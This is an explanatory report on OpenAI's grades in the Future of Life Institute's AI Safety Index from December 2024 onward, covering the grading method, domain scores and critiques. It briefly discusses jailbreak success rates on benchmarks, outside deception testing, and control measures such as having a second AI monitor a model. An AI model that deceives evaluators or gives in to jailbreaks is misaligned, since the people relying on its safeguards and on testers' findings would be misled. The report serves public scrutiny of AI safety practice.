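# OpenAI's grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, December 2024 to Winter 2025

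## The grades and how they are made

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, a report card on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A panel of outside academics and nonprofit experts assigns the grades, which range from A+ to F. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got a D+ in the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, published in December 2024. It got a C in the second, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*, and a C+ in the third, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*. Each letter grade corresponds to a numerical score on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

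| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) |
| OpenAI's rank | third of six | second of seven | second of eight |
| Risk Assessment | 2.10 (C) | 2.2 (C) | 3.00 (B) |
| Current Harms | 1.68 (D+) | 3.0 (B) | 1.77 (C-) |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.90 (D-) | 2.0 (C) | 2.55 (C+) |
| Existential Safety | 0.93 (D-) | 0.67 (F) | 1.00 (D) |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.43 (D+) | 1.7 (C-) | 2.54 (C+) |
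| Information Sharing | 0.88 (D-) | 3.0 (B) | 3.00 (B) |

Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, came first all three times.

FLI was founded in 2014, and Elon Musk was an early supporter, according to The American Bazaar. Its stated goal is to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes two FLI open letters. The earlier one called for a pause in AI training. The second, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. FLI's press page for the Winter edition, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, also reports a multimillion-dollar campaign in early 2026 for federal and state AI safety rules.

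On its web page for the first edition, *AI Safety Index* (2024), FLI says it wants the index to help the public tell real safety measures from empty claims. It also hopes that publicly comparable grades will give companies a reason to improve, and each report includes advice on how to do so.

### The six domains

Reviewers grade each company in six areas, which FLI calls domains. Within a domain FLI collects evidence under a number of indicators, each a single item such as whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy. The list of indicators has changed with every edition. In Winter 2025 there were 35:

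- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests a company has actually run on its current flagship model: whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for instance, and whether outsiders got to test it before release.
- Current Harms (7) is about how the models behave now. Most of the evidence is results on public safety benchmarks, along with user privacy, the watermarking of AI output and protection against customers who retrain a model to strip out its safeguards.
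- Safety Frameworks (4) concerns a company's published rules for what it will do when its models reach dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The indicators follow a scheme by SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management.
- Existential Safety (4) looks at plans and research for keeping AI that matches or exceeds humans under control. In December 2024 it went by the name Existential Safety Strategy.
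- Governance and Accountability (4) deals with legal structure (can the company put safety ahead of profit?) and with protection for whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10), which was Transparency and Communication in December 2024, covers openness about models, risks and incidents. It also takes in the company's stance on AI regulation.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. If a reviewer weighed the indicators within each domain equally, each Existential Safety indicator would therefore affect the overall score two and a half times as much as each Information Sharing indicator.

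### From evidence to a letter

FLI's staff gather model documentation, company policies, research papers, benchmark results and press reports. They also send each company a survey on matters that firms seldom disclose, such as what outside testers may publish. The Winter 2025 survey had 34 questions. Companies had from October 13 to October 31 to answer, and FLI stopped collecting evidence on November 8.

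Two days later the reviewers received grading sheets that set out the evidence company by company. The sheets covered eight companies and 35 indicators, or 280 entries, and reviewers had ten days, until November 20, to finish. Nobody had to grade every domain, but FLI required at least three reviewers for each one. A reviewer gives each company a single letter for the whole domain and can add a short justification. Indicators get no separate marks and have no fixed weights, so each reviewer decides which evidence matters most.

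FLI asks reviewers to grade companies against a described standard rather than against each other, so all of them could fail or all could get an A. In the December 2024 report, for example, an A in Risk Assessment requires a detailed understanding of all the risks of a company's systems, including their likelihoods, with external verification. A C means a serious effort with notable limitations, a D means the assessments are too thin to gauge the level of risk, and an F means the company has not seriously tried.

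FLI then converts the letter grades to numbers and averages them twice, first across reviewers within each domain and then across the six domains. Suppose three reviewers give a company a B (3.0), a C+ (2.3) and a C (2.0) in one domain. The domain score is 7.3 divided by 3, or 2.43. If one reviewer had given a grade one full letter higher, the domain score would rise by 0.33 and the overall score by about 0.06.

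For OpenAI's real scores in Winter 2025, the second step looks like this:

(3.00 + 1.77 + 2.55 + 1.00 + 2.54 + 3.00) ÷ 6 = 13.86 ÷ 6 = 2.31

Finally, FLI converts the 2.31 back into a letter using the boundaries of the American grade-point system, where D- starts at 0.7, D at 1.0, D+ at 1.3, C- at 1.7, C at 2.0, C+ at 2.3, B- at 2.7 and B at 3.0. FLI does not say how it treats scores between two boundaries, but the published scores and letters suggest that it rounds down, even when the higher boundary is much closer. Anthropic's 2.64 in Summer 2025 was 0.06 short of a B- and became a C+. In the same edition, OpenAI's 0.67 for Existential Safety became an F, just below the 0.7 needed for a D-. OpenAI's 1.68 for Current Harms in December 2024 became a D+, just below the 1.7 needed for a C-.

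This rule is a fairly safe inference, since the scores and letters in the domain tables of all three editions fit it. The only letter that doesn't fit is in the Summer 2025 scorecard, which lists DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, at D for Current Harms, while the domain table gives it 0.85 and a D-. The fourth edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July 2026, contains a similar slip. It lists OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in the results table and a C+ in one sentence of the text. The table is more reliable, since it also marks the grade as a fall from the previous edition's C+, and its other letters follow the rule. Under this rule, a company can rise from 2.30 to 2.69 and stay at C+, while a change of a few hundredths can change the letter if it crosses a grade boundary.

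### The panel

Max Tegmark, FLI's president and a professor at MIT, invited seven people to serve as volunteers on the first panel. They were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Stuart Russell, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the policy researcher Jessica Newman, and Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, a youth-led group that advocates AI regulation.

The Summer 2025 panel had six members. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT replaced Bengio, who had too little time, and Kasirzadeh paused her work because of a family emergency. In Winter 2025, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, brought the panel to eight. Five people (Krueger, Maharaj, Newman, Revanur and Russell) sat on all three panels. The July 2026 panel was back to seven members. Robert Trager of Oxford had joined, and Hadfield-Menell and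 Newman were no longer listed.

### Objections to the method

FLI has a policy agenda and also picks the indicators, the evidence and the judges, which could bias the grades. In Winter 2025, two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concerned FLI itself: whether a company had answered FLI's survey, and whether it had endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. A company that opposes such a ban can lose credit for its politics, whatever its safety practices. If a reviewer weighed the ten indicators evenly, these two would make up only a thirtieth of the overall score, or at most about 0.14 points. The survey had a larger effect in December 2024, when companies that did not take part, including OpenAI, lost a full grade step in the domain.

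FLI's main safeguard against bias is to have a panel do the grading, while its own staff only assemble the evidence. FLI says it chose reviewers who had expertise and no conflicts of interest, and that it preferred academics to people from industry. These criteria address financial and employment ties more than reviewers' outlook. FLI's Summer 2025 report describes Krueger's work as aimed at reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, and Revanur leads an advocacy group. A panel like this probably grades more harshly than randomly chosen AI researchers would, but it is harsh on every company, so this should affect OpenAI's grades more than its rank. There is no sign that Musk's early support led to better grades for his own AI company, xAI, which has never scored above a D overall.

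The secrecy of individual grades is harder to defend. FLI publishes only averages, along with selected comments from reviewers it does not name. A domain score of 2.5 could come from a panel split evenly between C+ and B-, or between A and D, and readers cannot tell which. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford reported how often their graders agreed in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), which scores AI developers on openness. Two researchers independently scored 1,400 pairs of developer and indicator. They agreed on 85.3% and settled the other 206 by discussion, and the developers could then contest the results before publication. FLI's account of its method mentions no stage at which companies see draft grades. FLI's reviewers can't fairly be expected to agree as often, since the adequacy of a plan for controlling superhuman AI is much more a matter of opinion than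 whether a company has disclosed something, but a published figure for how far they differ would still help.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that rates only safety frameworks, gives a written reason for the score on every criterion so that others can repeat the exercise. FLI publishes its grading sheets, with links to sources, and the full survey answers. Readers can therefore check the evidence the reviewers were given, but not how the reviewers got from that evidence to a grade such as a C.

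The weighting is part of what is missing. One reviewer in Summer 2025 put more emphasis on how companies treat and govern risks than on how well they identify them, because if nobody has the power to act, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot." Another expert could just as reasonably do the opposite. The choice affects the scores. SaferAI also rates the same frameworks, and FLI attributes the differences between the two sets of results to its panel's weights. FLI concedes that letting reviewers choose their own weights may make the grading inconsistent. It argues that experts should be able to stress what they judge most critical, and that fixed weights would only move the judgement to whoever set them.

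FLI cannot check what companies say about themselves and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. It also says it often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. The index omits some important matters. For example, it does not grade how well companies protect their model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, because they rarely disclose this. FLI tries to compensate by using primary documents where it can and investigative journalism for what companies are reluctant to disclose, but a company could still raise its grade by publishing more about what it already does. FLI advises readers to treat the index as "one input among many".

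*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises the objection that matters most for OpenAI's rise, which is that existing assessments capture a single moment and lack a quantitative baseline for measuring progress on specific practices. FLI replies in its Winter 2025 report that it now keeps its indicators largely the same between editions so that readers can follow how companies change. It had not done so between the first two editions, when the number fell from 42 to 33.

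## December 2024: D+

OpenAI scored 1.32 in the first edition, behind Anthropic (2.13) and Google DeepMind (1.55) and ahead of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (1.11), xAI (0.75) and Meta (0.65). Its flagship model at the time, o1-preview, scored highest of the six companies' flagships on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The Future of Life Institute told reviewers that industry leaders should meet a higher standard, because more capable models probably carry more risk.

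### Risk Assessment: 2.10 (C)

This was OpenAI's best grade, matching Google DeepMind's. Reviewers praised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for testing more rigorously than the other companies whether their models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They singled out OpenAI's uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do harm, and its tests for deception.

In the larger biology study, o1-preview and specialists who could use Google answered long questions about biological threats, and 44 experts with PhDs compared their answers. In the smaller one, six biology experts had access to the model for a week while answering such questions, and then described their experience. Both studies tested a version without safeguards, which is the right one to test if the concern is that someone will bypass them. Only the smaller study had participants use the model,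 and FLI's description of it mentions no control group. Anthropic's trial had 30 participants in three groups, one of which had only Google. One reviewer wanted larger and broader uplift studies.

Apollo Research, an independent testing group, deserves part of the credit for the deception tests because it ran them. Another group, METR, tested whether the model could act autonomously. OpenAI gave both groups several weeks of access and published their results. FLI rated OpenAI's own autonomy tests as partial because most of them were ordinary coding tasks.

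The most obvious gap was that OpenAI's bug bounty programme excluded flaws in the models themselves, so it did not pay outsiders for finding ways to make a model misbehave. Yet the company had signed commitments at the White House that included encouraging outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. Anthropic was offering up to $15,000 for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

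### Current Harms: 1.68 (D+)

Jailbreaks also hurt OpenAI here. Reviewers called its models "particularly vulnerable" to them, and the benchmark results in the grading sheets bear this out:

| Model | Violations (SEAL) | Successful jailbreaks per 100 requests (Gray Swan) | Share of risky requests refused (AIR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 67 | 4.15 | 63.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 1.55 | 92.7% |
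| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 1.34 | 82.2% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 1.94 | 58.7% |

SEAL and Gray Swan both measure how well models resist deliberate attempts to break them. AIR-Bench has 5,694 test prompts based on government regulations and company policies.

All three tests used GPT-4o, not OpenAI's flagship, o1-preview. The only benchmark in the sheets that covered o1-preview was TrustLLM, a broad test of truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy. o1-preview scored 0.722 out of 1, the fourth highest of six scores that ranged only from 0.696 to 0.757. Counting GPT-4o's results against OpenAI was fair, because the company still offered the model and let customers retrain it. But those results are weak evidence of how easily people could jailbreak o1-preview.

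The rest of the evidence was mixed. By default, OpenAI trained its models on conversations from free and Plus accounts but not on those of business customers. The panel criticised companies across the industry for training on user conversations by default. OpenAI labelled ChatGPT's images as AI-made only in their metadata, which FLI described as "trivial to remove". Google's watermark alters the image itself, and reviewers considered it a leading practice.

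### Safety Frameworks: 0.90 (D-)

Under its Preparedness Framework at the time, OpenAI rated each model's risk, with and without safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the chief executive decided with or without the group's support, and the board could overrule him. The group rated o1 as medium for persuasion and CBRN threats.

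Reviewers found that OpenAI's framework, like Google DeepMind's, gave too little detail for an outsider to judge whether it would work. They thought none of the three published frameworks, including Anthropic's, properly defined when a company would pause. Several also wanted strong outside oversight because they would not otherwise trust a company to report its risks accurately. OpenAI promised independent audits but left their timing to the advisory group, the chief executive and the board. The framework was still officially a "beta", and FLI could not tell whether OpenAI had fully implemented it.

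OpenAI got a D- even though it was one of only three companies that had published a framework. Its working system earned it only about half a point more than Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI, which had not published one and got 0.35. The grading scale explains much of this. For a C, a framework has to "probably protect society from unacceptable levels of risk", with some external mechanism that encourages the company to follow it. A company that is still writing its framework can get a D.

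### Existential Safety: 0.93 (D-)

OpenAI's main document in this domain was "Planning for AGI and beyond", a 2023 blog post of about 1,700 words. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the post, OpenAI says it will release weaker systems first and learn from them, use AI to help people check the output of more complex models, and later use AI to find better ways to align AI with human intentions. Reviewers thought these principles were reasonable but did not accept them as a plan. The passages FLI quotes contain no thresholds or deadlines, which supports the reviewers' view.

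OpenAI had come closer to a plan with its Superalignment team, announced in 2023. The team would build an automated researcher about as good as a human at alignment, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to find ways to align much smarter systems. To check the method, OpenAI would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its techniques detected them. The company promised the team a set amount of computing power. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in 2024. Leike complained that OpenAI's leadership had denied the team computing resources. The company promptly disbanded the team. FLI also cited a Fortune report that 14 of about 30 AGI safety researchers had left during the year.

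Some of the research continued, and the panel counted OpenAI among the three companies seriously studying how humans can stay in control of advanced AI. Reviewers thought its work on scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check alone) might succeed but was too undeveloped to rely on.

A C in this domain requires a strategy that will probably prevent catastrophe from superintelligent AI, and an A requires "strong quantitative guarantees". No company had either, and even Anthropic got only 1.57. The D- therefore reflects the immaturity of the whole field as well as OpenAI's own choices.

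### Governance and Accountability: 1.43 (D+)

Reviewers commended OpenAI's original structure, in which a nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary and capped the returns to investors. Their concern was with what had happened since, namely the disbanding of safety teams and the move towards a for-profit model. Superalignment was one of those teams. Another was the AGI Readiness team, whose head, Miles Brundage, left in 2024. The change of structure was still only a proposal. When FLI collected its evidence, the board was considering turning the company into a public-benefit corporation and giving its chief executive, Sam Altman, a stake. (The restructuring went through in 2025.)

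The grading sheet contains a good deal more that could have lowered the grade:

- In November 2023 the board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it, then took him back within days. An outside investigation later concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.
- In May 2024 OpenAI admitted that it had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company, under which they risked losing equity worth millions of dollars. The agreements had no end date and forbade people to mention that they existed. OpenAI said that it had since dropped them and had never taken back anyone's equity.
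- Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, admitted to a trial release of GPT-4 without waiting for approval from the two companies' joint safety board.
- In January 2024 OpenAI quietly removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies.

The published comments do not mention any of these four, so they do not show how much the four affected the grade. In OpenAI's favor, most board members were independent, and the board could reverse the chief executive's decisions on releasing risky models.

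### Information Sharing: 0.88 (D-)

The panel's main complaint in this domain was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had lobbied against legislation, particularly California's SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act.

SB 1047 proposed new safety requirements for AI companies. In August 2024 OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it, but stressed that it supported federal regulation. In the letter, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that the bill could drive talent out of California and that only a clear federal framework would keep the United States ahead of rivals such as China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says California’s AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024) also reported a warning of "broad and significant" implications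 for American competitiveness. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill.

A company can reasonably prefer one national law to a patchwork of state laws. But Anthropic, which also had concerns about the bill and lobbied to soften it, eventually told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk of xAI supported the bill.

In an older case in Europe, OpenAI sought to weaken the AI Act while publicly calling for stronger rules, as *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) showed using company documents. OpenAI successfully argued that general-purpose systems like its own should not fall into the "high risk" category, which carries strict legal requirements (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*). The company responded that European policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022,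 and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. In the grading sheet that reviewers read just before they chose a grade, FLI also made a claim about OpenAI's motive, writing that it lobbied "in order to evade regulations".

OpenAI did better on disclosure. It had published long safety reports on its models, and GPT-4 scored 49 out of 100 on Stanford's transparency index, close to Anthropic's 51 and Google's 47. Altman had also told Congress in 2023 that government regulation would be critical, and signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

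### The unanswered survey

FLI's survey for this edition had 85 questions, seven of which were comment boxes. The topics ranged from office security to existential risk. One question was what probability of causing a global catastrophe the company would accept without pausing development. Zhipu AI and xAI filled in the survey, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent links to public documents. OpenAI "decided not to support this project", according to FLI. OpenAI's entry in the appendix of company responses is a single line stating that it declined to share information, with no reason given.

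The penalty for not engaging was "one grade step" in Information Sharing. This almost certainly meant a whole letter grade rather than a third of one, such as the drop from B+ to B. The grading sheet has "one grade point" instead, and a point on this scale is the distance from a C to a B. FLI also considered a bonus for smaller companies, which it called "⅓ grade step" in one place and "1/3 extra point" in another, so a full step should equal a full point.

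Without the penalty, OpenAI would have scored about 1.88 in this domain, a C- instead of a D-. The higher grade fits the grading scale better, since a C describes a company that typically opposes safety regulation but has acknowledged catastrophic risks.

The overall grade is D+ on either reading. OpenAI's six domain scores add up to 7.92. Adding back a whole point gives 8.92 ÷ 6 = 1.49, and adding back 0.3 gives 8.22 ÷ 6 = 1.37, both below the 1.7 needed for a C-. OpenAI would also have stayed in third place, just behind Google DeepMind at 1.55.

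The penalty depended more on whether a company took part than on the quality of its answers. When asked whether it had an internal body to review the release of powerful models, xAI wrote "Not E's style" and still avoided the deduction. OpenAI answered part of FLI's survey for the next edition.

### Reactions

OpenAI does not seem to have commented publicly on the grade. Time asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic for comment, and none responded. Time also noted that the former leader of an OpenAI safety team had accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Other headlines were about the industry as a whole, such as IEEE Spectrum's "Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety" (as listed by the Future of Life Institute), while Tom's Guide led with Meta's F.

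The panellists mostly spoke about the industry too. FLI's press release, *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024), quotes David Krueger, who found it "horrifying" that companies whose leaders predict AI could end humanity have no strategy to prevent it. Tegan Maharaj told Time that good intentions can easily mislead a company that nobody holds accountable, and called for independent oversight. Stuart Russell went furthest, saying that no current safety work gives any quantitative guarantee and that the current way of building AI, with giant opaque models trained on enormous amounts of data, may never allow one. If it never does, no company that builds AI this way can get an A in Existential Safety, however much it spends on research.

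John McDermid, a safety engineer who directs the Centre for Assuring Autonomy in York, was not surprised by the low marks. In the University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024), he criticizes the companies' frameworks for relying on tests of finished models instead of designing for safety from the start. But for general-purpose tools like chatbots, he thinks the only realistic course for now is to test for broad harms and guard against them, and he regards designing such tools for safety as an open research problem. For AI that controls physical machines such as aircraft or cars, he would require several layers of protection that do not depend on the AI itself.

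## Summer 2025: C

OpenAI's overall score rose from 1.32 to 2.10 in seven months, the largest gain of any company in the index. Google DeepMind went only from 1.55 to 1.76, so OpenAI overtook it and came second. Three of the six domains supplied nearly all of the gain:

| Domain | Change in domain score | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Information Sharing | +2.12 | +0.35 |
| Current Harms | +1.32 | +0.22 |
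| Safety Frameworks | +1.10 | +0.18 |
| Governance and Accountability | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| Risk Assessment | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Existential Safety | -0.26 | -0.04 |

Information Sharing accounts for nearly half of the net gain. In FLI's press release for this edition, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, Hardin (2025) partly credits OpenAI's improved transparency for its move into second place. The improvement may have helped OpenAI catch up with Google DeepMind, but it did not put OpenAI ahead, since both companies scored 3.0 in Information Sharing. OpenAI's biggest lead over Google DeepMind was in Governance (0.7 points), followed by Current Harms and Safety Frameworks (0.5 each).

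### Information Sharing: up 2.12 to 3.0 (B)

OpenAI didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's first survey, which probably lowered its score in this domain by a whole point. It answered the second, which was much shorter. Answering was now one of six indicators, and FLI mentions no fixed deduction for not answering. Anthropic got an A- in this domain without answering. FLI had also moved lobbying, the panel's main complaint in December, to the Governance domain. The end of the deduction explains nearly half of OpenAI's 2.12-point increase, and the removal of lobbying probably explains a good part of the rest.

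Reviewers praised OpenAI's Model Spec and its regular reports on malicious use of its models. The Model Spec is a public rulebook of about 28,000 words on how the models should behave. It gives OpenAI's instructions priority over those of developers who build products on the models, and developers' instructions priority over users'. No other company in the index had published anything as detailed. The reports on malicious use named hacking groups and covert influence campaigns whose accounts OpenAI had banned.

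Neither practice was new. OpenAI first published the Model Spec in May 2024, and most of the misuse reports in the grading sheet also predate the index's first edition. OpenAI's additions in 2025 were two updates to the spec, two more misuse reports and a submission to a voluntary G7 reporting scheme that opened that February.

OpenAI still did not disclose its system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. It also told FLI that it had no written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities if a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk.

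### Current Harms: up 1.32 to 3.0 (B)

This was the highest score of any company in the domain, just above Anthropic's 2.8. The main reason was o3, OpenAI's new flagship model, which came first on two of the benchmarks in the grading sheet. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a set of five safety tests from Stanford, and 0.85 on AIR-Bench. In a public contest to manipulate AI agents, attackers succeeded in 2.46% of their chats with o3, compared with 1.45% for Anthropic's model and 5.90% for Meta's. o3 did less well on TrustLLM, where its 0.61 tied for fifth of seven, though the scores ranged only from 0.60 to 0.64.

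AIR-Bench offers the best comparison with December, when GPT-4o scored 0.63. But OpenAI's flagship at the time was o1-preview, not GPT-4o. In a study by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, automated jailbreaks succeeded with 86% of 50 harmful prompts on GPT-4o, but only 26% on o1-preview. Much of the apparent improvement in resisting jailbreaks had therefore probably happened before December.

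The evidence on privacy and watermarking barely changed.

### Safety Frameworks: up 1.10 to 2.0 (C)

OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The old version rated models from low to critical in four areas. The new one has two thresholds, High and Critical, and three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

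Some of the changes loosened the framework. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the areas it tracks, and it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. But if a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must now protect against the model itself before deploying it widely inside the company. The framework's suggestions include having a second AI monitor the model's actions or a human approve them.

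SaferAI scored the new version at 34%, close to Anthropic's 36% and well ahead of the other three published frameworks (19% to 26%). OpenAI did best on oversight, scoring 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk and 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk. It scored 25% for its policy on halting development when safeguards fall short, compared with Meta's 90%, and 1% for having a culture in which staff speak up.

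FLI's reviewers liked OpenAI's commitment to publish test results and its early efforts to involve outsiders. They criticised all the frameworks for covering too few risks and for not specifying what would trigger a pause. OpenAI said in the survey that it was still implementing its framework.

OpenAI received a C for a framework that earned about a third of the available marks, probably in part because the grading standard had become easier. In December, a C required some external mechanism to encourage a company to follow its framework, but by summer it required only "a moderate degree of confidence" that the framework would prevent catastrophe. OpenAI's revision of its framework was also a real change in policy.

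### Governance and Accountability: up 0.27 to 1.7 (C-)

OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. According to FLI, it did so only after the press exposed the exit agreements that put departing staff's equity at risk. Sam Altman apologised for the agreements, though leaked documents later showed he had approved the wording. In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements illegally kept staff from alerting regulators.

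Hardin lists the whistleblowing policy among OpenAI's improvements since December 2024. But the copy FLI links to has October 2024 in its file name, so OpenAI probably published the policy before the first edition came out.

FLI compared each company's policy with international standards on 29 points. OpenAI averaged 3.56 out of 10, the best of the seven, but ISO 37002, the international standard that FLI treats as the benchmark, averaged 8.35. OpenAI's survey answers fill in some of the details:

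- Staff can report anonymously, and investigators can hire outside experts without management's approval.
- The policy covers breaches of the Preparedness Framework and pressure to compromise on safety. OpenAI did not tick misleading outsiders about what its AI can do, which xAI did.
- It protects current employees and contractors from retaliation, but OpenAI did not tick former employees.
- There are no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report.
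- Departing staff no longer sign promises not to criticise OpenAI, except in specific cases where the promise is mutual. Confidentiality clauses can still restrict what they say in public, but not what they tell regulators.

Reviewers now marked OpenAI down here for lobbying against safety laws, as they did Google DeepMind and Meta. The grading sheet listed the older campaigns against SB 1047 and parts of the EU's AI Act, and added OpenAI's 2025 call for federal law to override state AI laws. FLI finished scoring in early July, too soon to credit OpenAI's commitment to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

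Reviewers also thought the planned restructuring would weaken OpenAI's ties to its mission. In December 2024, OpenAI had proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 under outside pressure, but still intended to turn its for-profit arm into a public-benefit corporation.

The final score was exactly at the boundary for a C-. xAI scored higher (1.85) and got credit for Elon Musk's support of SB 1047.

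### Risk Assessment: up 0.10 to 2.2 (C)

The panel called OpenAI and Anthropic's testing of models without safeguards a notable best practice. OpenAI had already tested o1-preview this way, which may be why its score hardly changed. FLI also recorded no trial of how much o3 helps people do harm, though December's reviewers had singled out OpenAI's uplift studies for praise.

Five outside groups tested o3 before its release: the American and British government AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs. According to the survey answers, the longest access any group had was two to three weeks, with caps on the number of queries. The testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish what they found before release, and OpenAI had the final say on what went into its own safety report. They finished only after OpenAI had made the model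 widely available to its own staff. Reviewers thought the non-disclosure agreements reduced the value of outside testing at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI also said that it had not fine-tuned o3 on dangerous tasks to find out how capable a determined attacker could make it. It argued that testing the model without safeguards was enough, since it does not release the model's weights. That is reasonable as long as nobody steals the weights, and FLI's grading sheet cites theft as a reason to do this fine-tuning.

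### Existential Safety: down 0.26 to 0.67 (F)

Reviewers attributed the F to a worsening safety culture at OpenAI. One wrote that the company's focus on safety had decreased over the past year and that it "has lost most of its researchers in this area". Reviewers also cited its failure to keep its commitments to the Superalignment team. When OpenAI launched the team in July 2023, it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the goal of solving the core technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. It disbanded the team ten months later, after Jan Leike complained about computing power.

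These are serious failures, but they do not explain the fall since December very well. All the OpenAI departures that have dates in the grading sheets happened in 2024 or earlier, and the first panel already knew about the end of Superalignment. Anthropic's score in this domain fell further, from 1.57 to 1.0, even though one reviewer called some of its research "world-leading". The panel may have become stricter with every company. Its overall complaint was that companies expected to build AGI within the decade but still had no "coherent, actionable plan" for it.

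The number of OpenAI's safety papers doesn't show a decline either. By the count that FLI used, OpenAI published two papers relevant to extreme risks in 2023, seven in 2024 and three in the first half of 2025. Its total of 12 is far below Anthropic's 32 and Google DeepMind's 28, and the count doesn't measure whether the work was as ambitious as Superalignment's.

OpenAI did little to reassure the panel. Its new strategy document, a blog post of about 3,000 words called "How we think about safety and alignment", sets out five principles, such as using several layers of safeguards and keeping humans in control. In the survey, OpenAI said that it had an internal plan for keeping AGI safe and controllable. When asked why it had not published the plan, it gave no reason and linked to the blog post. FLI also asked for the names and sizes of its technical safety teams. OpenAI could have used its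 answer to rebut the claim about lost researchers, but it replied only that it had "multiple teams", while xAI said that it had four people.

OpenAI's score earned an F, but was only 0.03 below the boundary for a D-, the grade Google DeepMind got with 0.77. Two Ds and an F from three reviewers, for example, would average 0.67, and changing one D to a D+ would raise the average to 0.77. The scores are therefore much stronger evidence that OpenAI belongs near the bottom of the scale than that it belongs below Google DeepMind.

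### How much the test changed

FLI cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, rewrote grading scales and replaced several benchmarks, and the panel changed slightly too. One rough way to gauge the combined effect is to look at the other companies. Of the five others in both editions, four also improved:

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | +0.78 |
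| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | +0.51 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | +0.48 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | +0.41 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | +0.21 |
| Zhipu AI | 1.11 | 0.62 | -0.49 |

The four gained 0.40 points on average, about half of OpenAI's gain. Some of that was real progress, since Meta and xAI had published their first safety frameworks (xAI's was a draft). But an easier test probably contributed, and it would have raised OpenAI's score too. The end of the survey deduction added another 0.17 points to OpenAI's overall score. Answering the survey is a change in conduct that helps outsiders, but it doesn't make a model safer.

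### Recommendations and reactions

FLI recommended that OpenAI rebuild its lost safety teams and show renewed commitment to its original mission. It also recommended keeping the nonprofit's powers strong enough to resist financial pressure. FLI describes its advice to companies as ways to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", which fits its advice that Anthropic publish a whistleblowing policy much better than it fits rebuilding OpenAI's safety teams. FLI also urged every company to publish a first concrete plan, however imperfect, for controlling the AGI it hopes to build.

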